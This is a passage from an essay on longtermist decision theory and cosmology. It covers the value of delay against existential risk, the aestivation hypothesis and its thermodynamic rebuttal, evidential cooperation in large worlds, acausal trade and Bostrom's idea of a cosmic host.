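A delay of ten million years lowers *V* by 1%. If survival is nearly certain, an extra percentage point of extinction risk also lowers it by about 1%. When survival is less certain, a one-point reduction in risk is worth a longer delay, because delay reduces value only in the futures where someone survives. For example, raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.81 would make up for a delay of about 12 million years. This fits Bostrom's statement that one percentage point is worth more than ten million years.

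The comparison looks just as lopsided when measured in lives. A billion years is ten million centuries, so a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of the 10<sup>45</sup> lives the future could contain. Humanity should therefore accept that delay if it reduces extinction risk by more than one in ten million.

Real resources won't disappear at an even rate, but the conclusion holds even if that assumption is far off. If they disappeared a hundred times as fast at the start, reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a hundred thousand years, and people alive today can change the date by decades at most. Speed looked more valuable than almost anything else because the numbers were enormous, but those same numbers make it nearly irrelevant compared with safety. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two,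 three and four".

Going slowly isn't always safer, because an extra century of preparation also exposes humanity to a century of other dangers. If those dangers had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone during that century, a hundred-year pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from new technology by more than that. The starlight lost during the pause would hardly affect the calculation. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom said he found it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth makes catastrophe more or less likely.

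People with a different final goal may reasonably refuse to put safety first. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are to people who exist or will exist, and nobody is wronged by never having been born. If everyone alive today will die before other galaxies are settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If medicine might keep some of them alive long enough to see that happen, they also have a strong interest in speed, since otherwise they will die of old age first.

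Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't argue that this view is the correct one overall. He has thus used similar arithmetic to support caution for one final goal and haste for another. A wide range of values, but not all, favours giving priority to safety.

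### The price of erasing a bit

Both arguments of 2003 assumed that a civilisation should use its resources as soon as it safely can. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that it should collect them early and then wait, perhaps for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer. It would also help explain why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe, since they might be asleep.

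The reason for waiting comes from the physics of computation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. Take a bit that may be either 0 or 1 and reset it to 0. It had two possible states before and has one afterwards, so its entropy, or disorder, has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so at least that much has to go somewhere else. Releasing heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. The heat must therefore satisfy

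*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

This is Landauer's limit. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, puts it at 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature and 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills the sky. He cites an experiment in which physicists moved a tiny bead into one of two wells. The more slowly they moved it, the closer the energy used came to the limit. By his figures, a fast logic gate in 2023 used more than 200,000 times the minimum for room temperature.

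The limit applies to erasing, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasing. It can store its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its original state. But errors build up in any physical machine, and a computer can't keep correcting them for ever without erasing something. Creating blank memory takes the same energy as erasing. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even a civilisation with perfect engineering can perform only a finite number of erasures before it runs out of energy.

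### Waiting for a colder universe

The background radiation gets colder as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.67 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, which the accelerating expansion of the universe sets. Since a joule pays for 1/(*kT* ln 2) erasures, the gain from waiting is the ratio of the two temperatures:

2.7 / (2.67 × 10<sup>−30</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>30</sup>

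With that multiplier, converting the Earth's mass into energy in the far future would allow more erasures than converting the entire observable universe today.

A civilisation probably couldn't obtain the whole gain. Below about 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin, further cooling doesn't prevent more errors, because particles slip through barriers by quantum tunnelling however cold they are. Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin as a more realistic working temperature, which the sky will reach in about 270 billion years. They estimate how many erasures the ordinary matter of a supercluster could power at each of the two lower temperatures in the table. The figure for today is based on the same energy.

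| Working temperature | Erasures, to the nearest power of ten | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K (today's sky) | 10<sup>85</sup> | none |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> K | 10<sup>93</sup> | 270 million |
| 10<sup>−30</sup> K | 10<sup>115</sup> | about 10<sup>30</sup> |

In the coldest case, the civilisation would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure while the heat radiated away. Haste is also wasteful at intermediate temperatures, because a civilisation that uses energy quickly heats itself up. Where its own heat sets the temperature, using energy 10,000 times as fast cuts the total number of erasures to a tenth.

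For a civilisation that could convert matter into energy, the stars in Bostrom's opening image waste very little, because a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its whole life. Such a civilisation might as well leave the stars burning. It would still have reason to claim matter early, because the expansion of space will eventually carry other clusters of galaxies out of reach. The plan becomes to settle early and consume late. Safety matters even more than before, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, because a catastrophe now would destroy a much more productive future.

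A civilisation that waits would have to leave machines on guard, because any faction that started early would use up what the rest were saving, and a newcomer could take over while the owners slept. It would also have to care about very distant rewards. Sandberg and colleagues think mature civilisations would care about them, partly because a sleeper doesn't experience the wait.

### When a fact about means matters more than values

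A gain of 10<sup>30</sup> from waiting would outweigh most disagreements about what is worth having. Suppose one civilisation shares your values exactly and uses its galaxies at once. Another waits, but it cares mainly about something else, and you would value only a millionth of what it makes. By your standards, the second would still produce 10<sup>24</sup> times as much value as the first, or 270 times as much with the more realistic gain. Christiano, by contrast, expected compromise with other people's values to reduce the value he got by only a factor of 10 or so. Someone who accepted the case for aestivation might therefore do more good by helping her descendants get their physics right than by persuading them to share her ethics.

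This holds only if the first civilisation never discovers the advantage of waiting. If both discover it, both gain by the same factor, and the one that shares your values is once again a million times better. Over billions of years, a competent civilisation would probably find any consideration that follows from known physics. An unseen consideration therefore matters most, compared with values, when it is hard to find or when civilisations have to act on it early.

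The multiplier also applies to harm. A civilisation that filled its galaxies with suffering would create 10<sup>30</sup> times as much of it by waiting, and one whose projects you considered worthless would still achieve nothing you value. People whose values can be fully satisfied with few resources might satisfy them without waiting.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly any goal can make use of more computation, an application of the instrumental convergence thesis. Hedonists, mathematicians and followers of Bostrom's two religions might all collect matter and then wait quietly to use it. But Sandberg and colleagues doubt that reasoning alone would produce enough agreement to explain why we see no civilisations, since one impatient civilisation, or one impatient group within a civilisation, would be visible. An old civilisation might have to enforce the wait on everybody in its territory.

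### One bit of order for one bit of error

About two years after the case for waiting appeared, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published an objection, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). Bennett had done much of the early work on reversible computing, including a 1973 paper that Sandberg and colleagues cite. The three accept Landauer's limit but reject the assumption that the entropy has to go into the sky.

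Landauer's formula gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which depends on the temperature of whatever receives the heat. Erasing uses up negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy measures how far a system is from its maximum disorder, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature.

Two blocks of metal can show how this works. Suppose each takes one joule to warm by one degree, and one is at 400 kelvin while the other is at 100. An engine between them can run on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one, and use the power to pump disorder out of a computer's memory and into the blocks. It stops when both blocks reach 250 kelvin. Their total energy hasn't changed, but their entropy has risen by

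ln(250/400) + ln(250/100) = ln 1.5625 ≈ 0.446 joules per kelvin

Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives about 4.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> erased bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the calculation, so the answer would be the same in a trillion years. The universe today contains many things that are at different temperatures or otherwise far from equilibrium, and all of them can absorb entropy in this way.

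Bennett and colleagues also built a simple model to identify the assumptions behind the original argument. Their imaginary civilisation has a memory tape, a machine for erasing it, a sky that gets colder and a very unusual energy store, which can supply a vast amount of work but can't absorb any noticeable entropy. All the entropy therefore has to go into the sky, and waiting is exactly as beneficial as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. Real energy stores, however, can absorb entropy too. Bennett and colleagues think the original argument was based on confusing energy with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work.

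Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised the informal argument fairly, though he didn't endorse their model. His paper had mentioned that a civilisation could erase information using something other than energy, such as a collection of particles whose spins all point the same way. It set this possibility aside because making such a collection would presumably take work, unless an unused one already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues think nature contains an enormous amount of unused order, most of it in more ordinary forms than aligned spins.

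### What remains of the case for waiting

Waiting does have a place at the very end. Imagine that a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it, so that everything is at one temperature *T*<sub>R</sub>. The only difference left is between this matter and the sky. If the matter has heat capacity *C* and the sky is at temperature *T*, the number of bits the civilisation can still erase is

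*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*<sub>R</sub>/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*<sub>R</sub>/*T*))

With matter at 10 kelvin and the sky at 2.7, the second bracket equals about 1.4. With the sky at 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin, it equals about a billion. A greedy civilisation that used the temperature difference today would gain almost nothing from exploiting each later fall in temperature, because the yield from each small step shrinks with the square of its size. Halving the steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total halves. A patient civilisation would therefore gain about 700 million times as much.

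The same formula shows how many later erasures a civilisation would give up by making some now. Suppose it left the two metal blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin and drained the heat from both into a very cold sky at the end. It would get exactly the same total number of erasures if it evened out the blocks' temperatures today and drained them later. Each erasure today therefore means one fewer later, whereas the original argument implied up to 10<sup>30</sup> fewer. Most of the erasures may still happen in the far future, but starting now doesn't reduce the total, provided that the civilisation keeps its heat from leaking into the sky.

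Bennett and colleagues think a civilisation could put off even the final wait. It could build a large insulated box, trap some of the background radiation inside and run an engine between the box and its warmer matter. The entropy would go into radiation that the civilisation still controls, so it could reverse the process later. It could keep building boxes until it ran out of matter. The cooling of the universe gives a civilisation one more reason to seize as much as it can, including cold, inert matter that looks useless, rather than a reason to sleep for a long time. The same applies to goals that don't involve computing, such as moving stars to make a work of art, because friction creates entropy too.

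Some recent work takes the reply into account. Gurses lists a stock of low-entropy matter among the places where a civilisation can dispose of entropy. Garrett (2026), who proposes in *Slysh haloes* to look for computers in the cold outskirts of planetary systems, calls the case for waiting disputed. Bennett and colleagues qualify their own conclusion. They ignore the finite size of atoms, the limits of insulation and the thinning out of the background radiation, and they say that a finite supply of that radiation might undermine both sides of the argument. They have shown that doing nothing brings no general advantage in the present universe, but whether waiting would help after everything has reached one temperature remains open.

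### Which resource is scarce

The two sides disagreed because they treated different resources as scarce. A civilisation should wait if energy is scarce and all its waste heat goes into the sky, but it need not wait if order is the scarce resource. Other limits would change the plan again.

A civilisation limited by energy can already find cold places in space. Garrett calculates that an object orbiting a star like the Sun settles at about 28 kelvin at 100 times the Earth's distance and at 12 kelvin at 550 times. A computer near Landauer's limit can erase thirty times as many bits per joule at 10 kelvin as at room temperature. A black hole with a billion times the mass of the Sun is much colder, at about 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues mention black holes as an alternative place to put heat, and say that one of this size will stay colder than the background radiation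 for another 520 billion years.

A civilisation short of building material would make the opposite choice, because it would do better with small, hot machines close to its star. Cold machines need huge surfaces to shed their heat, and Garrett reports the astronomer Jason Wright's result that doubling the output of a complete shell around a star takes sixteen times the mass.

Pushing a computation forward at a finite rate creates something like friction, and Bennett and colleagues note that each step creates less entropy if it takes longer. But errors accumulate with time, so a civilisation that wants to save negentropy should run at some intermediate pace. This is a reason to work slowly, but not to stop. Two civilisations with the same final goal could build in different places and run at different speeds just because one is short of matter and the other of energy.

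### How far to trust a new consideration

The aestivation argument used well-tested physics and put the gain from waiting at 10<sup>30</sup>, but its conclusion was still wrong for the present universe. Ordinary caution offers little protection against such mistakes, because when the estimated gain is this large, almost no amount of doubt changes the decision. A reader who gave the argument only one chance in a million of being right would still calculate an expected gain of 10<sup>24</sup> and choose to wait.

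That calculation is flawed because it compares one huge possibility with nothing. It leaves out equally large considerations, not yet heard, that might favour acting early, such as the reason to seize cold matter that Bennett and colleagues found when they examined the argument. This supports Bostrom's advice to react less strongly to a new argument than it seems to deserve, though he doesn't say by how much. Someone who discounted every new consideration by half would still have waited, but ignoring them all would mean still trying to settle space a few seconds sooner.

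Checking the argument worked better than discounting it. Three people found the mistaken assumption with only a few pages of standard thermodynamics, and a civilisation that planned to sleep for a trillion years could first look for errors for a few thousand years. Spending resources is usually harder to undo than waiting, so the civilisation would have another reason to check before spending them.

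The priority on safety has lasted better than the plans for using the resources. It depends on the future being very valuable and on delay wasting only a small part of that value. Sandberg and colleagues made the future look more valuable, which strengthened the case for protecting it. Bennett and colleagues removed the reason to sleep, but safety still matters because a civilisation that destroys itself can't compute now or later.

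## Cooperation with civilisations one will never meet

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argues that civilisations with different final goals should serve one another's goals, even if they are too far apart ever to communicate. If he is right, many civilisations could follow the same standard while keeping their own final goals.

### Choices as evidence

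Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people must each answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives every other player $2, and answering D gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. They all know that Hofstadter picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this.

A player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C, whatever the others do. But if everyone answers D, each gets only $5, whereas if everyone answers C, each gets $2 from each of the 19 others, or $38. Oesterheld thinks a player should answer C, because her doing so is evidence that the others will too, even if they aren't exact copies of her. If answering C rather than D raises the probability that each of the others answers C by *c*, she can expect to gain 38*c* dollars for the $5 she gives up, so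 C is the better choice once *c* exceeds about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

Oesterheld thinks the idea has few uses on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about what other people will do. But the universe may be vast or infinite. If so, it probably contains many civilisations, some of which think about such problems much as we do. Like the players, these civilisations can't affect one another. The idea that they should cooperate anyway is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

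In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and hardly any is left where she lives. With her remaining resources she could remove a little more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art has nearly run out of interesting things to make, but her world is still full of wars and suffering animals. She could relieve much of that suffering while giving up little art. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

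### When a compromise pays

Imagine a million civilisations that want joy and a million that want beauty, all out of reach of one another. Each can devote its galaxies to its own goal, which yields 10 units of what it wants and none of what the other million want. Or it can build a compromise that yields 7 units of joy and 7 of beauty.

A joy-seeking civilisation that compromises gives up 3 units of joy. Its choice is also evidence that other joy-seekers will compromise, and each one that does so costs it another 3 units, because it cares about joy wherever it occurs. But its choice is evidence about the beauty-seekers too, and each of them that compromises adds 7 units of joy. Let *c*<sub>own</sub> be the amount by which its choice raises the probability that another joy-seeker compromises, and *c*<sub>other</sub> the corresponding amount for a beauty-seeker. The expected change in the total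 amount of joy is

−3 − (3 × 999,999 × *c*<sub>own</sub>) + (7 × 1,000,000 × *c*<sub>other</sub>)

With so many civilisations, the 3 units lost at home hardly matter, and compromise pays when

7*c*<sub>other</sub> > 3*c*<sub>own</sub>

Compromise therefore adds joy only if the correlation with the other side is more than three-sevenths, or about 43%, of the correlation with one's own side. If *c*<sub>own</sub> is 0.2 and *c*<sub>other</sub> is 0.1, compromise adds about 100,000 units of joy. If *c*<sub>other</sub> is only 0.08, it loses about 40,000. If both correlations were a hundred times weaker, compromise would still gain in the first case and lose in the second, because only their ratio determines which happens. In a universe with just one civilisation on each side, by contrast, compromising at a correlation of 0.1 would gain an expected 0.7 units of joy and lose 3.

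The two sides need not be in similar positions. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, defines each side's leverage as the benefit it can give the other for each unit it gives up. If at least one side can adjust how much it helps, a deal that suits both exists when

leverage of A × leverage of B × (*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *c*<sub>BA</sub>) / (*c*<sub>AA</sub> × *c*<sub>BB</sub>) > 1

Here *c*<sub>AB</sub> is the evidential influence that members of A think they have on members of B, and *c*<sub>AA</sub> is the influence they think they have on one another. The number of civilisations on each side cancels out, because a lopsided deal can make up for a difference in numbers.

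Finnveden applies this to agents who want only paperclips and agents who want only staples. The paperclip lovers live where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, so they can make six staples for each paperclip they forgo. The staple lovers pay $6 for either. With only one agent of each kind, each having an influence of 0.1 on the other, the product would be 6 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06, and no deal would be possible. With huge numbers of both, and an influence of 0.2 within each group, the product would be 6 × 1 × 0.01/0.04 = 1.5, and a deal would be possible. If the groups are equally large, the staple lovers would make between two and three paperclips for every paperclip the paperclip lovers gave up.

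Under this deal, the paperclip lovers make staples and the staple lovers make paperclips, so anyone who inferred their final goals from what they make would get both wrong. Civilisations that cooperate in this way therefore share a standard for deciding what to do, but they may do quite different things to meet it.

Oesterheld's proposed standard is a weighted sum of the utility functions of everyone who cooperates, with weights that give each of them the same gain. All of them should maximise this sum. A civilisation doesn't have to help the one that helps it. If A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, then A still has reason to help B, because doing so is evidence that C will help A. Nobody has to check afterwards either, because the evidence comes from similar reasoning and not from fear of being caught.

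Some civilisations have no reason to cooperate with others they will never meet. According to Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the argument applies to agents with "universe-wide values", who would care most about effects beyond their own reach if those effects were large enough. A civilisation that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing from what happened elsewhere. There are also goals that outsiders can't serve. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, gives the example of distant beings who value eating ice cream themselves.

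### Which theories of choice accept this

The argument fails under causal decision theory, because nothing a joy-seeking civilisation does can cause a distant beauty-seeker to compromise, so compromising would only lose it 3 units of joy. Under evidential decision theory the argument works, since the civilisation's compromise is still evidence about what the others do. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that some variants of causal decision theory count such evidence too. Under functional decision theory, the argument depends on a logical connection between the agents' choices, like the one between two calculators working out the same sum. Exact copies clearly have this connection, but Nguyen and Aldred point out that nobody has made the theory precise enough to settle whether merely similar minds do.

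Nguyen and Aldred include a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed that challenges the causal theory. In it, Bob has written a proposition on a slip of paper, and you must take one of two bets on the proposition.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The proposition is that the past was such that it would cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays more whether that is true or false, and nothing you do now can change the past, so Ahmed thinks a causal reasoner must take Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, it is nearly certain that the proposition is false and that you will lose $1, while if you take Bet 2, you can expect to win $1. Some philosophers have amended the causal theory to deal with this. A reader of Nguyen and Aldred thought no amendment was necessary, because choosing Bet 2 makes the proposition true.

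The evidential theory also faces a difficult case. Susan would enjoy a cigarette. She believes that smoking is harmless but that some people have a condition which causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking would apparently be evidence that she has the condition, so the theory seems to imply that she should abstain, even though abstaining can't protect her. The usual reply is that she already knows how much she wants to smoke, and given that knowledge, she learns nothing more from lighting the cigarette. This reply saves the theory but somewhat weakens the case for evidential cooperation, because a civilisation that already understood its own reasoning very well might likewise learn little about distant civilisations from its final choice.

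Someone who is unsure whether the causal or the evidential theory is right might still cooperate. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even a small credence in the evidential theory should decide the matter, because far more is at stake according to that theory. In the example of joy and beauty, compromise loses 3 units if the causal theory is right and gains about 100,000 if the evidential theory is, so a credence above about 0.003% in the evidential theory favours compromise. This is uncomfortably like the argument that a one-in-a-million chance justified sleeping for a trillion years, and it assumes that we can compare the stakes under two theories that disagree about what counts. Nguyen and Aldred share the discomfort, but think nobody should be so confident in the causal theory that the argument has to rest on such tiny credences.

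A separate and less serious worry is that we have only a small influence on each distant civilisation. If a box holds a million balls and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue balls. Similarly, many small, independent influences add up to a large and fairly certain effect. This would not hold if the influences were all-or-nothing, so that our choice was probably not evidence about what any other civilisation does.

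Even causal reasoners can sometimes arrange beforehand to cooperate. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes an imaginary brand that forces whoever bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. A common ancestor would want all its descendants to take every such brand, and a binding commitment could have the same effect. The colonies of one civilisation could therefore have good reason to commit themselves before they lost touch, but civilisations that evolved separately never have that opportunity.

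### Weak correlations and unknown values

Even for evidential reasoners, cooperation depends on how strongly they correlate with agents who want something else. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If *c*<sub>other</sub> were only a tenth of *c*<sub>own</sub>, a compromise would have to give the other side more than ten times what one's own side gave up. The compromise between joy and beauty would fail, because it gives the other side only 7 units for the 3 given up.

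Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, explains why correlations might be this fragile. He argues that one agent's decision is evidence about another's only if they accept compatible theories of choice, revise their beliefs in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. People revise their beliefs so erratically that the same person might respond differently to an argument on different days, depending on her mood or on who makes it. Buhler compares agents whose decisions match to animals that look and behave alike, which usually share an ancestor. He concludes that most agents whose decisions match ours either roughly share our values or have values we can't predict.

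Buhler wrote this in 2023 and says it may not reflect his present views. He accepted the argument for cooperation in theory and doubted only that it should change what humans do. Civilisations that had reflected for a million years might revise their beliefs much less erratically, and those that lasted might reason in similar ways because those ways work. But DiGiovanni thinks his doubts probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

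Nguyen and Aldred reply that agents with very different options may still face the same abstract decision about whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who makes that commitment. A civilisation with one planet and one with a thousand galaxies could both face this decision. But two agents can make the same decision by unrelated reasoning, so their reply deals with differences in circumstances better than with differences in how agents think. Nguyen and Aldred also mention an unpublished argument that the differences in circumstances are serious enough to make the whole idea irrelevant.

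Learning more could weaken the correlations further. A superintelligence that already knew everything we were going to do might regard our choices as fixed, and it could then infer nothing about them from its own. Nguyen and Aldred therefore think that a civilisation that wants to cooperate in this way may have to decide when to stop learning about others. The alternative is to be "updateless", which means keeping to the policy that looked best before it learned its own position. Reflection usually helps people reach their goals, but here learning more could deprive a civilisation of the benefits of cooperation.

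Cooperation is also harder because we don't know what distant civilisations want. Oesterheld concedes that we can't tell what they would think about abortion or mass surveillance. He thinks that biological and cultural evolution offer weak evidence about their broader values, and that our descendants will be better at working those values out. Until then, wrong guesses would reduce the gains from cooperation. If each side guessed the other's values correctly only half the time and produced nothing useful when wrong, a compromise would give 3.5 units on average instead of 7, and *c*<sub>other</sub> would have to be 86% of *c*<sub>own</sub> instead of 43%.

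Estimates of the value of cooperation differ. According to Nguyen and Aldred, Oesterheld thinks acting on the idea is worth about as much to his values as having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. Carlsmith, whom Buhler quotes, suspects that anything people attempt with their present understanding will look misguided later, even if the decision theory turns out to be right. He compares our position to an early rung on one of Bostrom's deliberation ladders. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the research took place, says in its *Overview* that it doesn't currently treat the subject as a priority. These doubts make it hard to recommend any particular compromise today, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that some very advanced civilisations will cooperate, since those civilisations could know far more about one another.

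### Trading with a model of the other side

Acausal trade is related to evidential cooperation but depends on prediction rather than similarity. The bargain takes the form "I will do this for you if you do that for me". The two parties can't communicate, so each has to work out what the other would do, perhaps by simulating it.

Suppose the joy-seekers have a good enough theory of how civilisations develop to model one kind of beauty-seeker. They learn from the model that these beauty-seekers will make some room for joy if, and only if, they predict that the joy-seekers would make room for beauty. The joy-seekers then have a reason to make room for beauty, even though their reasoning is nothing like the beauty-seekers'. Evidential cooperation would give them no such reason, because their choice would be poor evidence about minds so unlike theirs.

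But acausal trade needs far more knowledge. Each side must be able to model the other, know that the other can model it, and avoid getting stuck while each waits for the other's decision. Usually, each side also needs some way to verify that the other would keep its part of the bargain. Humans are in no position to do any of this. If very advanced civilisations can, the strongest of them may influence events in places they will never reach.

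### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) sets out the idea of a cosmic host, which was used in one of the language-model tests. The host is whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos, by which Bostrom means everything that exists, including any other universes. It might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation in which we live, or a god.

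Bostrom thinks there probably is such a host, because there are several ways for one to exist. We may be living in a simulation that somebody runs. The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, and some physical theories imply many universes. Religious traditions describe beings powerful enough to qualify. Humans might also create a member of the host by building a superintelligence. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were four independent ways for a host to exist, each with a probability of 30%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 76%. In reality, the ways are not fully independent, and a host that exists somewhere may have no interest in us.

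If the host does take an interest in us, it need not be able to reach us to influence what we do. A member of the host could do something in its own territory that we care about, if its model of us behaves in a certain way. This is acausal trade with a much stronger partner. Members might also care how we act only because other members will take our actions into account.

Bostrom suggests that there may be cosmic norms, much as there are norms within a club or between countries, and that we would have reason to respect them. One reason is self-interest, since our fate might depend on whether we conform. He also offers three kinds of moral reason:

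- Morality may partly consist of such norms or of idealised versions of them, an extension of his proposal in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*.
- Even if it doesn't, ordinary morality may ask us to be considerate. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it.
- If morality is objective, the host probably knows more about it than we do. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, would judge better than the average member of a host that surpasses us in almost everything else.

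These reasons are much weaker when we don't know what the host wants. The passengers on the train have said they want the window open, but nobody has heard from the host. The argument from the host's superior knowledge also assumes that beings who are much better at physics are likely to be better at ethics, which Bostrom's own remarks on the orthogonality thesis give reason to doubt. If morality consists of the host's norms, however, a host that cared mainly about monuments might make monuments part of morality, unless idealising its norms removed that concern.

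In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom guessed that the norms include avoiding harm to things the host probably cares about, cooperating where everyone can gain, contributing resources to the common pool and being modest. Most of this would be sensible advice even if there were no host. The host would make a practical difference only where its norms conflicted with what we would have done anyway, and we are least able to guess those norms.

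### Humility in building a superintelligence

Bostrom's main practical conclusion is that people should want any superintelligence they build to be a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the cosmic host's norms and doesn't insist on getting its own way. He thinks caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth might be selfish on a cosmic scale. Nguyen and Aldred reach a similar conclusion from evidential cooperation, that people should try to make powerful AI systems cooperative towards other value systems.

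Bostrom says we should also be humble about how much say we should have, and not insist on whichever voting scheme seems fairest to us. Votes could go to each person, each civilisation or each joule of free energy, and earlier or more powerful civilisations might get more. He adds that even approaching the host as a problem in game theory might be morally suspect, which is in tension with complying for prudential reasons.

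Bostrom also considers what kind of newcomer the host would welcome. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so a superintelligence with human values could be content with a modest share. One with an insatiable goal would be a worse neighbour, unless most members of the host shared its goal. The host might want us to build a superintelligence, since it could work out the norms and apply them in places the host can't reach. He infers that the host would dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that nobody ever builds one, but might accept shorter delays that make the result safer.

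This would mean shaping a superintelligence, the most powerful thing people will ever build, around the presumed wishes of beings who may not exist. If a superintelligence had prudential reasons to respect cosmic norms, it would presumably find them for itself. Bostrom agrees, and says the choice of its values matters mainly if the reasons are moral, because an agent without moral motives could understand moral reasons and still not care about them.

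### How cosmic norms could form

A norm is a rule that its followers keep because they expect others to keep it too. A rule does not become a norm just because a strong party imposes it on a weak one. Civilisations could arrive at norms through contact, by bargaining over influence in places that none of them fully controls, or by acausal coordination, which covers evidential cooperation and acausal trade.

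| How norms form | What would happen | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Neighbours trade, negotiate or fight, and settle on rules that each expects the other to keep | One side is strong enough to dictate terms, or neither can make believable promises |
| Bargaining over influence | Civilisations agree in advance how far each may shape events outside its own territory | Conquest costs no more than influence, or promises are not believable |
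| Acausal coordination | Civilisations that never meet adopt policies they expect others to adopt | Their reasoning is too different for them to correlate or to model one another |

Distance limits the norms that civilisations could establish through contact. A message to the Andromeda galaxy and its reply would take about five million years, so neighbours couldn't negotiate over each new problem and would have to agree on general policies. They could monitor their common border but could hardly check what happened deep inside each other's territory, so a ban on invasion could survive much more easily than a ban on cruelty to digital minds.

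Bargaining over influence makes sense only while persuading, paying or setting an example takes fewer resources than seizing a region by force. That has often been true on Earth, but whether it holds between stars is unclear. Weaker parties might also accept an arrangement because they have no choice. They would then have a prudential reason to comply, but much less moral reason.

Acausal coordination avoids the delays, but all the doubts about correlation apply to it. It would probably work best among civilisations that are already alike, so it would help least where goals differ most.

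The idea of one host with one set of norms would also fail if advanced civilisations lacked stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some might hide for fear of attack, and some might leave others alone on principle. Others could be asleep, as Sandberg and colleagues suggested, and reject what the rest had agreed when they woke. If only a small minority of civilisations took part, they would have little claim to represent the cosmos. We may also be early, and no civilisations may have agreed to anything yet.

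Bostrom treats a unified host as one possibility among many. At the other extreme, its members might work against one another or not coordinate at all. He points out that even enemies can favour a common norm, as when two countries at war both wish that a third party were strong enough to make them stop.

### Bargain or convergence?

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which the members of a host could come to act together. First, they may come to want similar things as they develop. Enlightened minds may tend towards the same preferences, or societies may do so once they can redesign themselves with the help of AI advisers. Nearly all AI systems that do not turn out as their makers intended might even end up with the same unintended goal. Second, the members may have different goals but coordinate.

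We can tell whether civilisations have converged or struck a bargain by asking what would change if the other side disappeared. If the joy-seekers discovered that the universe was small and contained nobody else, they would stop making room for beauty and go back to producing 10 units of joy. Civilisations that had converged on wanting both joy and beauty would carry on as before. By this test evidential cooperation is a bargain. Oesterheld describes it as effectively adopting a new utility function, but the joy-seekers use the weighted sum only to decide how to act, and joy is still all they want for its own sake.

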